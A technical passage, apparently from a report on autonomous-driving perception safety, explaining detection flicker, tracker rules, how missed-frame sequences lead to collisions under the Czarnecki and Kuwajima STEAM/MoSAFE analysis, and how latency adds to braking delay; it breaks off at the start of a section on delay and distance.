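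This objection is weaker than it seems, because no table lists every output either. A detector can draw a box in the wrong place in millions of ways, and an analyst covers them all with one row for "box in the wrong place". A failure mode is a group of possible errors, and it is useful if those errors have similar effects. The same applies to sequences. Under the assumptions of the illustration above, every gap of more than 0.8 seconds that begins within 25 metres of the pedestrian ends in a collision at 50 km/h. One row could cover all these sequences, and its severity rating would mean more than the rating for "detector misses pedestrian".

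The harder task is to find the boundaries of such groups. The 0.8 seconds and 25 metres depend on the tracker, the planner, the brakes and the car's speed, so an analyst can't derive them from the detector alone. They also change when another team updates one of those parts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observed that ISO 21448 suggests analysing the system's architecture for insufficiencies but provides no concrete method for doing so, and little detailed guidance on rating severity. They proposed describing errors as sequences and classifying the sequences into patterns. That makes the number of rows manageable, but the table will still lack any pattern that no one on the team has thought of.

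## Why do detections flicker, and what does a tracker make of it?

To include flicker in a hazard analysis, a team needs to know what causes it and how the rest of the driving stack handles it. Flicker starts in the detector, and its effect depends on whether the tracker can still match the object to its track.

### Why the output changes when the scene does not

Consecutive camera images are never identical, because the car moves and the camera adds noise. A person's outline may shift by a single pixel. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed that such a shift can drastically change a network's output. Image networks shrink the image in stages by keeping only some of the values, for example every second one. Unless the network first removes the finest detail, that detail turns into a false coarse pattern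 that changes when the image shifts. This effect is called aliasing. Training on shifted copies of images helps only with images that resemble the training set.

Larger networks reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) took two crops of the same image, one pixel apart, and compared the labels. DINOv2, a large vision model, gave both crops the same label 97.6 percent of the time. At ten frames a second, with a one-pixel shift between frames, the remaining 2.4 percent would mean a changed label about every four seconds. No one-pixel shift changed the label for 93.5 percent of the images, so roughly a third of the shifts changed it for the rest. A perception system with this weakness would label most objects consistently but flicker often on a few.

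Detections also flicker because a detector reports only the boxes whose confidence score is above a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and a pedestrian scores 0.52, 0.49 and 0.53 in three frames, the detector misses the pedestrian in the second frame, although the scores hardly differ. *Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) attributes such brief misses to partial occlusion, lighting, motion blur and changes in an object's size. Missing boxes may be more common than wrong labels. In *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that moves, rotates or resizes objects within still images, detectors mostly lost boxes and seldom replaced them with wrong ones.

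Many detectors also draw several boxes around one object and then delete the duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score and removes any other box whose overlap with it exceeds a set limit. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In a crowd, the overlapping box may belong to a second person. On crowded images, *Order Matters* (2026) found that suppression with an IoU limit of 0.7 removed correct boxes, while limits of 0.8 and 0.9 left more duplicates. If two people walk side by side and their boxes overlap by 0.69 in one frame and 0.71 in the next, a limit of 0.7 keeps both boxes in the first frame and deletes one in the second.

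Finally, sensors can disagree. Suppose the software takes the label from whichever sensor is more confident. If the camera scores "pedestrian" at 0.55 and the lidar scores "cyclist" at 0.54, the order can reverse in the next frame, and the label changes with it. In the Tempe crash, the software treated the pedestrian as a new object when lidar took over from radar. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, recommend combining sensors as a remedy for unstable predictions, since one sensor may still detect an object that another has lost. They also warn that sporadic detections and varying scores make fusion harder.

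### How common flicker is

The best-known early measurement comes from *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019). The researchers took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side. Four people compared the frames in pairs and discarded about a fifth of the pairs, mostly because the object, background or blur had visibly changed. The researchers then scored 45 image classifiers on the chosen frame and on the worst frame in its group.

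The median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and by 10 on the other. The best classifier on the first collection fell from 84.8 to 70.2 percent. Of the objects it had recognised, it misnamed about one in six in at least one nearly identical frame. Three object detectors lost a median of 14 points in mean average precision, the standard detection score. The score still fell by 11 to 12 points when the researchers ignored the labels and checked only the boxes.

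Scoring the worst of about twenty frames is a harsh test, and a tracker can ignore a single bad frame. Shankar and colleagues noted that another group, using a milder measure, had found a loss of only about 3 percent. Their results show that flicker was common, but not that it lasted long. They also found that further training on video frames raised one classifier's accuracy by 13 points on the first collection but left the drop to the worst frame at 15 points.

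Current detectors still flicker. Standard versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, process each frame separately, and *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) notes that this can make their predictions unstable when an object is briefly hidden or blurred. Taherin and colleagues ran three recent detectors on 200 dashcam clips and matched the detections to objects they were already following. In 61 percent of the frames in which YOLO26x ran, at least one established object had no matching detection. The figure was 56 percent for both YOLO11x and RF-DETR. RF-DETR has no suppression step, so suppression can't be the main cause.

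These are percentages of frames, not objects. If ten objects were in view and the detector missed each one independently about 8 percent of the time, it would miss at least one in about 56 percent of frames. Some of the missing objects may also have been out of sight.

Camera motion accounts for part of the flicker too. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested models that label every pixel of drone video. For one model, 30 percent of pixels changed label between consecutive sampled frames, and 26 percent still did after the researchers corrected for the drone's movement.

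Using several frames can make a network more accurate, but networks that do so are not always steadier. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025), a small YOLO detector was most accurate when given seven adjacent frames. In *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that divide the space around a car into small cubes and label each cube. With SurroundOcc, which uses one frame at a time, 92 percent of the cubes in static regions kept their label from one frame to the next. With BEVFormer, which also uses three earlier frames, 84 percent did. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks with a memory can carry noise forward along with useful information.

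### What a tracker does in each frame

SORT (Simple Online and Realtime Tracking) is the basis of many later trackers. According to the pseudocode in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), it repeats five steps in every frame:

1. **Predict.** The tracker moves each track forward: predicted position = last position + velocity × time since the last frame.
2. **Match.** It calculates the IoU between every predicted box and every new detection. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then finds the pairing with the greatest total overlap. The tracker rejects pairs that overlap too little.
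3. **Update.** For each matched pair, new position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position). The gain K lies between 0 and 1. A Kalman filter calculates it and makes it larger when the prediction is less certain. The filter corrects the velocity in a similar way.
4. **Delete.** The tracker counts how many frames in a row each track has gone unmatched. When the count reaches a limit, it deletes the track and its velocity.
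5. **Create.** Each unmatched detection starts a new track.

A new track begins with a velocity of zero, as *Comparative study of multi-person tracking methods* (2023) explains. The tracker also has to confirm the track before relying on it. DeepSORT, an extension of SORT described in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017), treats a track as tentative for its first three frames.

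Flicker causes problems when a tracker matches new boxes to existing tracks. If a box is missing, the track has nothing to match. If the box jumps sideways, the overlap may be too small, so the tracker records a miss for the old track and starts a second one for the same person. A changed label has the same effect in a tracker that matches only boxes of the same class. That rule keeps a pedestrian's track from attaching to a passing car. *COVTrack++* (2026) uses a similar restriction to recover weak detections and reports that it filtered out false matches. The restriction relies on the observation that a detector tends to give the same object the same label in adjacent frames, even if the label is wrong, which doesn't hold when labels flicker.

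Even after the tracker accepts a new track, its velocity estimate is unreliable. Suppose each detected position has an independent random error of about 0.1 metres. At ten frames a second, a straight line fitted through three positions gives a velocity with a typical error of 0.7 metres per second, nearly half a pedestrian's walking speed of 1.5 metres per second. With ten positions, the error falls to 0.1 metres per second. The tracker can therefore confirm a track after three frames, but it needs closer to a second of detections to estimate the velocity reliably.

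### A sequence of hits and misses

A hypothetical tracker receives ten frames a second. It confirms a track after three detections in a row and deletes a confirmed track at the fifth miss in a row. It deletes a tentative track at the first miss and passes only confirmed tracks to path prediction.

| Frames | Detector | Tracker | Velocity available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3 hits | Starts a track and confirms it in frame 3 | From frame 3 |
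| 4–7 | 4 misses | Moves the track along at its last velocity | Yes |
| 8 | Hit | Matches the track and resets the miss count | Yes |
| 9–13 | 5 misses | Moves the track along, then deletes it in frame 13 | Until frame 12 |
| 14–15 | 2 hits | Starts a tentative track | No |
| 16 | Miss | Deletes the tentative track | No |
| 17–19 | 3 hits | Starts another track and confirms it in frame 19 | From frame 19 |

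The system has no velocity estimate for the pedestrian in frames 13 to 18, although the detector finds the pedestrian in four of those six frames. A car at 50 km/h covers 8 metres in that time. The system's estimate in frame 19 is again rough.

The sequence contains nine hits and ten misses. If they came in a different order, with three hits at the start and then never more than two misses in a row, the tracker would keep the velocity from frame 3 to the end.

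Label flicker can be more harmful than missing boxes. Suppose the detector draws a perfect box around the pedestrian in every frame but switches the label between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" every two frames. If the tracker matches only within a class, each tentative track gets two detections and then a miss. No track reaches three detections, so the planner never receives the pedestrian.

A single lasting change of label is less serious under these rules. The tracker keeps the old pedestrian track until its fifth miss, and the new bicycle track is ready after three detections, so the planner has two objects in the same place for two frames and always has at least one. The software in the Tempe crash had no such overlap.

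Newer trackers often replace the separate steps with a network that carries a learned description of each object from frame to frame. These trackers can still make an identity switch, giving a new identity to an object they were already following. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) found that the descriptions change more abruptly in the frames before a switch.

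### How long to hold a track, and how soon to trust one

The simplest way to bridge gaps in detection is to delete tracks later. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Immortal Tracker* that deleting tracks too early was the main cause of identity switches in the 3D trackers of the time. Their tracker kept the tracks of unseen objects by predicting their motion, which avoided 96 percent of the vehicle identity switches caused by early deletion.

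The drawback is that the system may keep objects that are no longer there. Suppose a pedestrian walks toward the lane at 1.5 metres per second, passes behind a parked van and stops. A tracker that holds the track for three seconds moves it 4.5 metres further, perhaps into the car's lane, and the car brakes although nobody is there. Taherin and colleagues measured this effect on video with five frames a second. When they kept a lost object's predicted box for up to two frames, average precision rose from about 0.58 to 0.62. Holding the boxes for five or eight frames reduced accuracy, because outdated boxes remained on the screen.

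These two results are compatible because average precision penalises every outdated box, while a count of identity switches doesn't penalise a tracker for remembering an object that has left. A designer can use both findings by letting the tracker keep an object in memory after it stops reporting it to the planner. If the object reappears near its predicted position, the tracker can then restore the object's history.

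A moving car can't repair a broken track afterwards by joining its pieces. *Geometry Beats Estimated Depth* (2026) joined such pieces and raised its association score, which measures how well a tracker keeps identities, from 14.5 to 16.7. But the method needs later frames, so it works only on recordings.

Confirmation has the opposite trade-off, because requiring more detections rejects more false objects but delays the response to real ones. If a detector reports a false object at some spot in 1 of 100 frames, and these errors are independent, it will do so in three given consecutive frames only once in a million. In practice, false detections are less random, since a poster of a person looks like a person in every frame. For real objects, flicker multiplies the delay. The table gives the average number of frames until confirmation, assuming that detections are independent and must be consecutive.

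| Chance of a hit in each frame | 3 hits required | 5 hits required |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 frames | 6.9 frames |
| 70% | 6.4 frames | 16.5 frames |
| 50% | 14 frames | 62 frames |

At ten frames a second, if the detector finds a pedestrian in half the frames, the tracker takes 1.4 seconds on average to report that pedestrian under the looser rule and 6.2 seconds under the stricter one. Requiring three hits within any five frames, for example, would shorten the delay but admit more false objects. *SimpleTrack* (2021) shows that such delays cause missed objects. On recorded drives, the detector's own misses gave a false negative rate of 0.215, and the tracker, which waited two frames before reporting a new object, added another 0.119.

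### Smoothing and its costs

Some remedies change the network itself. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) modifies an image classifier to remove fine detail before shrinking the image. The share of images that kept their label after a random shift rose from 83.7 to 99.2 percent in a very small model, with no loss of accuracy. In this test, pixels pushed out on one side of the image re-entered on the other, which doesn't happen when a real camera turns, but the classifier was also more robust than similar models to realistic shifts. The method needs more computation and does nothing about lighting, blur or occlusion.

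When detection scores hover around one value, a tracker can use two thresholds. A detection needs a high score to start a track, but a lower score is enough to continue it. Requiring more evidence to leave a state than to stay in it is called hysteresis. *SimpleTrack* used weak detections in this way and reduced early deletions by 86 percent for vehicles and 70 percent for pedestrians. However, after an object leaves, a weak box nearby can wrongly extend its track.

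Averaging over time is simpler still, but can hide real changes. Exponential smoothing computes the new average as α × current output + (1 − α) × old average, so a smaller α gives more weight to the past. Yu and colleagues applied this to SurroundOcc's output. With α = 0.15, the stability score for moving objects rose from 58 to 89, but the accuracy score, averaged over classes, fell from 20.3 to 11.8. At this α, when a new object's raw score jumps from 0 to 1, the average takes five frames to pass 0.5.

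Their remedy, a small trained network that corrects the current output using earlier frames, achieved a stability score of only 61 but slightly improved accuracy. It took 0.01 seconds per frame when added to another network. Smoothing can also fail to help. In *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026), a method that raised scores using earlier detections more than doubled the number of boxes without improving accuracy. However, the test used images from the detector's training set, which favours the unsmoothed detector.

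A tracker can carry over the probabilities of all classes instead of only the most likely label. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) multiplies each class's old and new probabilities, then divides the products by their sum. Suppose a detector with two classes, "pedestrian" and "bicycle", gives "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7 in four frames. If each frame is labeled separately, the label changes to "bicycle" in the third. The combined "pedestrian" probabilities are 0.70, 0.84, 0.78 and 0.89, so the tracker's label stays "pedestrian".

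The formula assumes that frames are independent given the true class, but consecutive frames are not, because they show nearly the same image. If a detector wrongly gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.6 in twenty frames for the same reason each time, the formula gives a combined probability above 0.999. The combined probability is also slow to change. If a cyclist gets off and walks after twenty frames at 0.7 for "bicycle", it takes another twenty frames, or two seconds, at 0.7 for "pedestrian" before the two classes are equally probable. Engineers can limit both effects by capping the combined probability or giving older frames less weight, but then more of the flicker remains in the output.

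The method also works only if the tracker has matched the boxes correctly. If two people cross and the tracker swaps them, each person's probabilities are combined with the other's. If the tracker matches only within a class, a changed label breaks the track, so the probabilities from before and after the change are never combined. A team that adds this kind of smoothing therefore has to relax the class restriction and accept some of the false matches it was meant to prevent.

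## How many missed frames does it take to cause a crash?

A tracker can keep track of an object through a few missed frames, but after a longer gap the planner acts as if the road were clear. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated how long a gap must be to cause a crash when a car is braking gently behind a stopped vehicle. In their example, missing fewer than 19 of 150 frames cannot lead to a collision. With 19 or more, the outcome depends on when the misses happen and whether they are clustered.

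### Errors as sequences

The calculation is part of a larger proposal to account for time in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a defective part. The first half of the proposal is a vocabulary called STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model).

An error sequence consists of one component's errors over successive frames, with their order and timing, such as "vehicle ahead missed in frames 26 to 45 and 66 to 87". A hazardous error pattern describes a class of sequences that can lead to dangerous vehicle behaviour, such as "vehicle ahead missed in at least 19 of 150 frames". STEAM describes the vehicle's behaviour in the same way, for example as "no braking in at least 19 of 150 steps".

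STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the harm, the sensor's input or both. Road friction affects only the harm, by changing the stopping distance. The colour of the stopped vehicle affects only the camera image, and the vehicle's presence affects both. A team can therefore work out which braking failures are dangerous before it knows anything about the detector. Colour and fog matter only later, when the team estimates how often the detector causes those failures.

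The second half presents a method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), that runs in the opposite direction to FMEA. The analyst starts from the collision, finds the vehicle behaviour that would cause it, and works backward through the components to the errors that would cause that behaviour.

### How long the car can go without braking

In the example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) toward a stopped vehicle in its lane. It plans to brake at a steady 1 m/s² and stop 5 metres behind the vehicle. Stopping takes 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 seconds. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s².

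At each step, the planner calculates the deceleration it needs as speed² / (2 × distance to the stopping point). If the tracker outputs no vehicle, the planner treats the road as clear and accelerates at 1 m/s² until the car is back at 15 m/s. A gap in detection therefore delays the braking and also makes the car speed up.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima found that braking has to stop for at least 1.97 seconds before the car can touch the vehicle. They leave out the derivation, but the following calculation gives the same number:

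1. When the gap begins, the car is moving at speed v and braking as planned. The stopped vehicle is v²/2 + 5 metres ahead.
2. During a gap of τ seconds, the car covers vτ + τ²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + τ.
3. It then brakes at 8 m/s² and needs another (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop.
4. The car just touches the vehicle if the distances in steps 2 and 3 add up to the distance in step 1. This equation gives a critical gap τ for each speed v. The smallest is √(7 × 5 / 9) = 1.97 seconds, at a speed of 2.5 metres per second.

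The same equation gives how much the critical gap changes during the approach. In the first row, the car is already at its maximum speed.

| Speed when the gap begins | Distance to the stopped vehicle | Shortest gap that ends in contact |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 117.5 m | 6.9 s |
| 10 m/s | 55 m | 3.7 s |
| 5 m/s | 17.5 m | 2.3 s |
| 2.5 m/s | 8.1 m | 2.0 s |
| 1 m/s | 5.5 m | 2.3 s |

Missed frames are most dangerous near the end, when the car is moving at little more than walking speed. Before that, the car has enough room to make up for lost braking, and after it, the car is so slow that it takes longer to cover the last few metres.

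The 1.97 seconds does not depend on the starting speed of 15 metres per second, but it does depend on the planned stopping point, 5 metres behind the vehicle. If that distance were 2.5 metres, a gap of 1.4 seconds would be enough for contact.

By this calculation, a gap of exactly two seconds leads to contact but not a serious crash, because the impact speed is no more than 1.5 metres per second, or about 5 km/h. Czarnecki and Kuwajima linked longer gaps to the severity classes of ISO 26262, using injury statistics for belted front-seat occupants of the approaching car.

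| Severity class | Impact speed | Shortest interruption that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| S0, no injuries | Up to 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) | 1.97 s |
| S1, light to moderate injuries | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 s |
| S2, severe injuries | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 s |
| S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries | Above 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) | 3.57 s |

The last entry looks like an error, because the method that reproduces the other three entries gives 3.37 seconds with the published parameters. The injury estimates are cautious because they treat the car's change of speed in the crash as equal to its impact speed, although the change is only about half the impact speed if the two vehicles weigh the same.

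An error that lasts for the whole approach can be much less harmful than a short gap. In another test of the model, the car braked with only half the force it needed throughout. It overshot its stopping point by less than 2 metres, well within its 5-metre margin. The planner kept recalculating the braking it needed and commanded more as the distance shrank, which it can't do for a vehicle that is missing from its input.

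### Why one unbroken gap is the worst case

Czarnecki and Kuwajima used a theorem to avoid testing every possible sequence of interruptions, but their paper omits the proof. According to the theorem, for any set of separate interruptions, some single interruption of the same total length leads to a faster impact.

In one example, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, 4.0 seconds in total, cause a collision at 6 metres per second. A single well-timed interruption of 2.39 seconds has the same result.

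The car can recover between gaps. Suppose the 1.97-second gap from the calculation above is split into two halves, with half a second of braking between them. After the first half, the car is moving at 3.5 metres per second, and braking as hard as it can stops it within the half-second. It is therefore stationary when the second half begins, and it ends up 3.9 metres behind the vehicle instead of touching it.

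The analyst can therefore ignore how the interruptions are arranged and count only their total length. If the total is too short to cause contact as one gap, it is also too short in any other arrangement. Rounding 1.97 seconds down to whole steps gives the limit of 19 steps.

### From the brakes back to the detector

To find the perception errors that would interrupt braking in at least 19 steps, Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the weakest precondition, an idea from the mathematical checking of computer programs. The weakest precondition for a component's output is the broadest condition on the input that guarantees that output. For a dangerous output, it covers exactly the inputs that produce it.

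The planner stops braking in exactly the steps where the tracker reports no vehicle. The weakest precondition for "no braking in at least 19 of 150 steps" is therefore "the tracker reports no vehicle in at least 19 of 150 steps".

The tracker is harder to analyze because it drops a vehicle only after a set number of misses in a row. Whether 19 missed frames become 19 steps without a vehicle depends on how the misses are grouped. An exact description of the dangerous sequences would be complicated, so the researchers used a larger set that is easy to describe. They reasoned that 19 or more steps without a vehicle require at least 19 missed frames, because the tracker in their model can hide misses but never adds any.

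The resulting pattern, "vehicle ahead missed in at least 19 of 150 frames", contains every dangerous sequence of misses but also many harmless ones, such as 19 misses spread evenly over the approach, which the tracker would bridge completely. The limit of 19 allows for misses that begin before the tracker has found the vehicle. If the tracker is already following the vehicle and can bridge nine missed frames, a single gap would need to last about 28 frames to be dangerous.

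The backward analysis stops at the detector because no one can list all the images in which a neural network would miss a vehicle. The developer therefore has to estimate from test drives how often the pattern occurs in different weather and traffic. ISO 21448 calls for developers to identify the conditions that trigger such errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider this often infeasible and not strictly necessary, because a measured rate for each kind of situation can support a safety argument even if nobody knows why the detector failed.

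The claim that a tracker never adds misses depends on the tracker's rules. In the model, a single detection is enough to restore the vehicle's exact distance, but many real trackers wait for several detections before they report a new object. The hypothetical tracker in the previous section, for example, needs three in a row.

Suppose this tracker loses the stopped vehicle after five misses, and the detector then repeats a cycle of two hits and one miss. No new track reaches three detections, so the planner receives no track of the vehicle for two seconds, although the detector has missed it in only 11 frames. With such a tracker, the limit of 19 would not be safe, and the analyst would have to recalculate the precondition.

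### A check in a simulator

Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested their prediction in a detailed simulator on WISE-ADS, a complete driving stack with a neural-network lidar detector, a Kalman filter tracker, and separate planners for behaviour and path. The simulator modelled a 2015 Lincoln MKZ that the same software had driven on a test track.

They first adjusted the model to this car's braking, acceleration and reaction time, so its results are not comparable with the limit of 19. In the new scenario, the car stopped within 56 frames if nothing went wrong. The model predicted that 7 missed frames would be safe if the tracker had not yet found the vehicle. If the tracker had already found it, it could keep track of the vehicle through another 9 missed frames, which raised the safe number to 16.

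The researchers then deleted the stopped vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 frames in a row, starting at the moment the model identified as most dangerous. They tested each length 100 times.

| Missed frames in a row | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 16 | Predicted safe by the model |
| 23 | 0% |
| 24 | 17% |
| 27 | 100% |

The model was thus too cautious by about seven frames, mainly because it assumed the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the gap, while the simulated car accelerated more gently. An error in this direction reduces performance somewhat but not safety, since a developer who followed the model would demand a better detector than necessary.

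No collisions were observed at 23 missed frames, but they were certain at 27, only 0.4 seconds more. The exact threshold is uncertain because 100 runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers nevertheless treated 23 as safe and proposed limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames.

The experiment used only unbroken gaps, because the theorem implied that interrupted ones would be less harmful. It therefore tested neither the theorem nor the assumption that the tracker recovers immediately. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours in total on one desktop computer. Testing random sequences of misses, instead of using a model to choose their timing, would have taken far longer.

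The 19-frame example is simpler than the simulation. It assumes perfect estimates of distance and speed, no reaction delay, and a planner with only a few lines of rules. Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled six scenarios, including a slower vehicle that merges ahead and a leading vehicle that brakes hard, but they describe a simulator check only for the stopped vehicle. They left steering errors to future work. Their backward analysis also doesn't suit systems that consist mainly of neural networks. Engineers can't set limits for the signals between the parts of such a system, because those signals have no clear meaning.

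The pattern also covers only missed detections. In the Tempe crash, the system tracked the pedestrian until impact, so a count of missed frames could have been zero. A team would need a separate pattern for label changes, based on how its own tracker and path prediction respond to them.

### The same miss rate, scattered or in runs

A developer who knows the dangerous pattern still has to find out how often it occurs, which can't be calculated from the detector's miss rate alone. For example, suppose a detector misses the stopped vehicle in 5 percent of frames, or an average of 7.5 of the 150 frames in an approach.

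With an average of 7.5 misses per approach, 19 or more misses occur in about 2 of 10,000 approaches if the misses are independent. If they always come in runs of 20, the average approach contains 7.5 / 20 = 0.375 runs, and roughly one approach in three contains such a run. Approaches with 19 or more misses are therefore more than a thousand times as frequent when misses come in runs, even though the miss rate is the same.

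Most of these runs would still be harmless. By the equation above, a two-second gap leads to contact only if it begins while the car is slowing from 3.1 to 2.0 metres per second, which takes 1.1 of the 15 seconds. If the tracker bridged none of the missed frames, about 3 in 100 approaches would end in contact, at walking speed or less. A tracker that bridges nine frames would prevent all of these contacts, but not those from runs of 30 missed frames.

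Real misses probably lie between the two extremes. Researchers often model them with a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame. *PEM* (2023) uses such a chain to generate perception errors for simulated tests. If the miss rate stays at 5 percent, the average length of a run of misses determines how often long runs occur.

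| Average length of a run of misses | Approaches with a run of 20 or more |
|---|---|
| 2 frames | About 6 in a million |
| 5 frames | About 2 in 100 |
| 10 frames | About 9 in 100 |

These figures are also illustrative. They show that a developer has to measure the length of the runs as carefully as the miss rate.

A miss rate of 5 percent is realistic. *The missing link*, an earlier paper by the same group, examined a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The car's emergency braking was only slightly stronger than its normal braking, so it could make up for very little lost braking. Interrupting the braking for half a second, or five frames, was enough to cause a crash. The tracker took another nine missed frames to lose the vehicle, so 14 misses within 55 frames could cause a crash.

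The researchers found that a lidar detector missed the car ahead 5.2 percent of the time in ordinary scenes. After adding a margin for sampling error and assuming that misses are independent, they estimated that at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches would contain 14 misses.

Nearly 90 percent of that estimate came from crowded scenes, which made up only 3.5 percent of the data. The detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars there than in other scenes, but the researchers had only 67 crowded frames with a car ahead, so the margin of error was wide. More data might have reduced the estimated risk without any change to the detector.

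They also warned that independence is a fair assumption only for typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably miss that car in all later frames too. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 would then be of little use for such cars, which may cause most of the long gaps.

Some methods still set requirements without specifying duration. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an acceptable accident rate for the whole vehicle and derives a maximum rate of missed and false detections and a maximum error in an object's position or speed. These limits are easier to test than a pattern of misses, but they don't account for clustered misses unless the developer also specifies how long a miss must last to count.

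### How clustered real misses are

Recent measurements show that detectors can miss the same vehicle for much longer than two seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of three perception systems with hand-labelled objects in two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In one nuScenes recording, a system that combines lidar and cameras missed a vehicle directly ahead in 38 labelled frames, which is about 19 seconds at two labelled frames a second. In an Argoverse 2 recording, the same system had no match for a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds.

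The researchers picked these cases as examples, so they don't show how common such gaps are. An object also counted as missed if the centre of its detected box was more than 2 metres from the labelled position, although a planner might have reacted to the misplaced box. Kaul and colleagues point out this limitation. In the 19-second case, the detector may also have found the vehicle between the labelled frames.

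The two gaps also had no effect on the recorded drives, because the perception systems weren't controlling the car. The researchers calculated the hardest braking the recording car would have needed at any point to avoid the missed vehicle. For the 16-second gap, this was only 2.4 m/s², since both vehicles were slowing down. Of all the missed cars in nuScenes for which the calculation gave hard braking (4 m/s² or more), roughly 90 percent were not in the recording car's path.

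*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) provides indirect evidence from many more frames. CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side in 15 percent of 6,019 nuScenes frames.

They then trained a monitor to recognise such frames from the detector's internal signals. It scored 0.692 for misses in the current frame and 0.687 for misses 1.5 seconds later, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If misses came and went at random, the monitor should do much worse at predicting later ones. Yatbaz and colleagues say errors that persist from frame to frame may partly explain the result. But difficult scenes also last for several seconds, so the detector could be missing different objects in turn.

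*GateTrace* (2026) separates the effect of clustering from the number of misses in another task, counting people who cross a line in videos of crowds. The researchers deleted half of the observations before the system counted the crossings. The system still found about 90 percent of the crossings when the deletions were scattered, but only 22 percent when they were consecutive. Thirteen deletions in a row left a gap of 0.56 seconds, just longer than the 0.5 seconds after which the counting rules reset. This threshold is much like a tracker's limit on missed frames, and scattered deletions rarely reached it.

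None of these studies reports how often gaps of each length occur for vehicles in the car's path, which a developer would need to know for the braking example. Existing public data may be too limited to show this. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, had too little data when they studied wrong detections rather than misses. Frames from one recording resemble each other, so they aren't independent tests. When they counted whole recordings instead, neither nuScenes nor KITTI contained enough to show that a detector met any of the error limits they considered.

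If a developer observes n independent approaches to a stopped vehicle and none contains the dangerous pattern of missed frames, the pattern's true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The full nuScenes collection has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Even if every scene contained one such approach and none showed the pattern, the developer could conclude only that it occurs in fewer than about 3 of 1,000 approaches. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches without the pattern.

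## How does latency turn a correct output into a dangerous one?

A detector that finds every object in every frame can still contribute to a crash if its output arrives late. A box around a pedestrian shows where the pedestrian was when the camera took the image. If the box arrives 100 milliseconds later, a car driving towards the pedestrian at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is already 2 metres closer than the image shows. The box still matches its frame, so a test on labelled images would score it as correct.

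### Where the time goes

The detector's computing time is only part of the latency. Here is an illustrative budget for a car that takes ten images a second and has to brake for a pedestrian who steps into view.

| Stage | What takes the time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Average wait for the next image, plus exposure and readout | 0.07 s |
| Inference | The detector computes boxes and labels | 0.08 s |
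| Confirmation | The tracker waits for two more detections | 0.20 s |
| Planning | The planner computes a new path and speed | 0.05 s |
| Actuation | The brakes build up force | 0.20 s |
| Total | | 0.60 s |

In 0.6 seconds the car covers 12 metres, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 0.9 metres, about half the width of a car. The frame rate doesn't show this delay, because a stack can work on several frames at once and deliver ten results a second, each more than half a second old.

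Flicker lengthens the confirmation stage. If the detector finds the pedestrian in only 70 percent of frames, three detections in a row take 6.4 frames on average, and the total rises to 0.94 seconds. Predicting a path takes longer still. In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) counted eight sensor readings as enough to predict where another road user is going, which would take 0.8 seconds at ten readings a second. Filtering out flicker adds the same kind of delay as Uber's one-second suppression of braking in the Tempe crash.

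Actuation can take longer than all the computing. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) fitted a Toyota Corolla with an add-on driving computer. When the computer requested a steering change, the wheel took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90 percent of it if the car was rolling, and 4.0 seconds if the car started from rest.

### How much distance a delay requires

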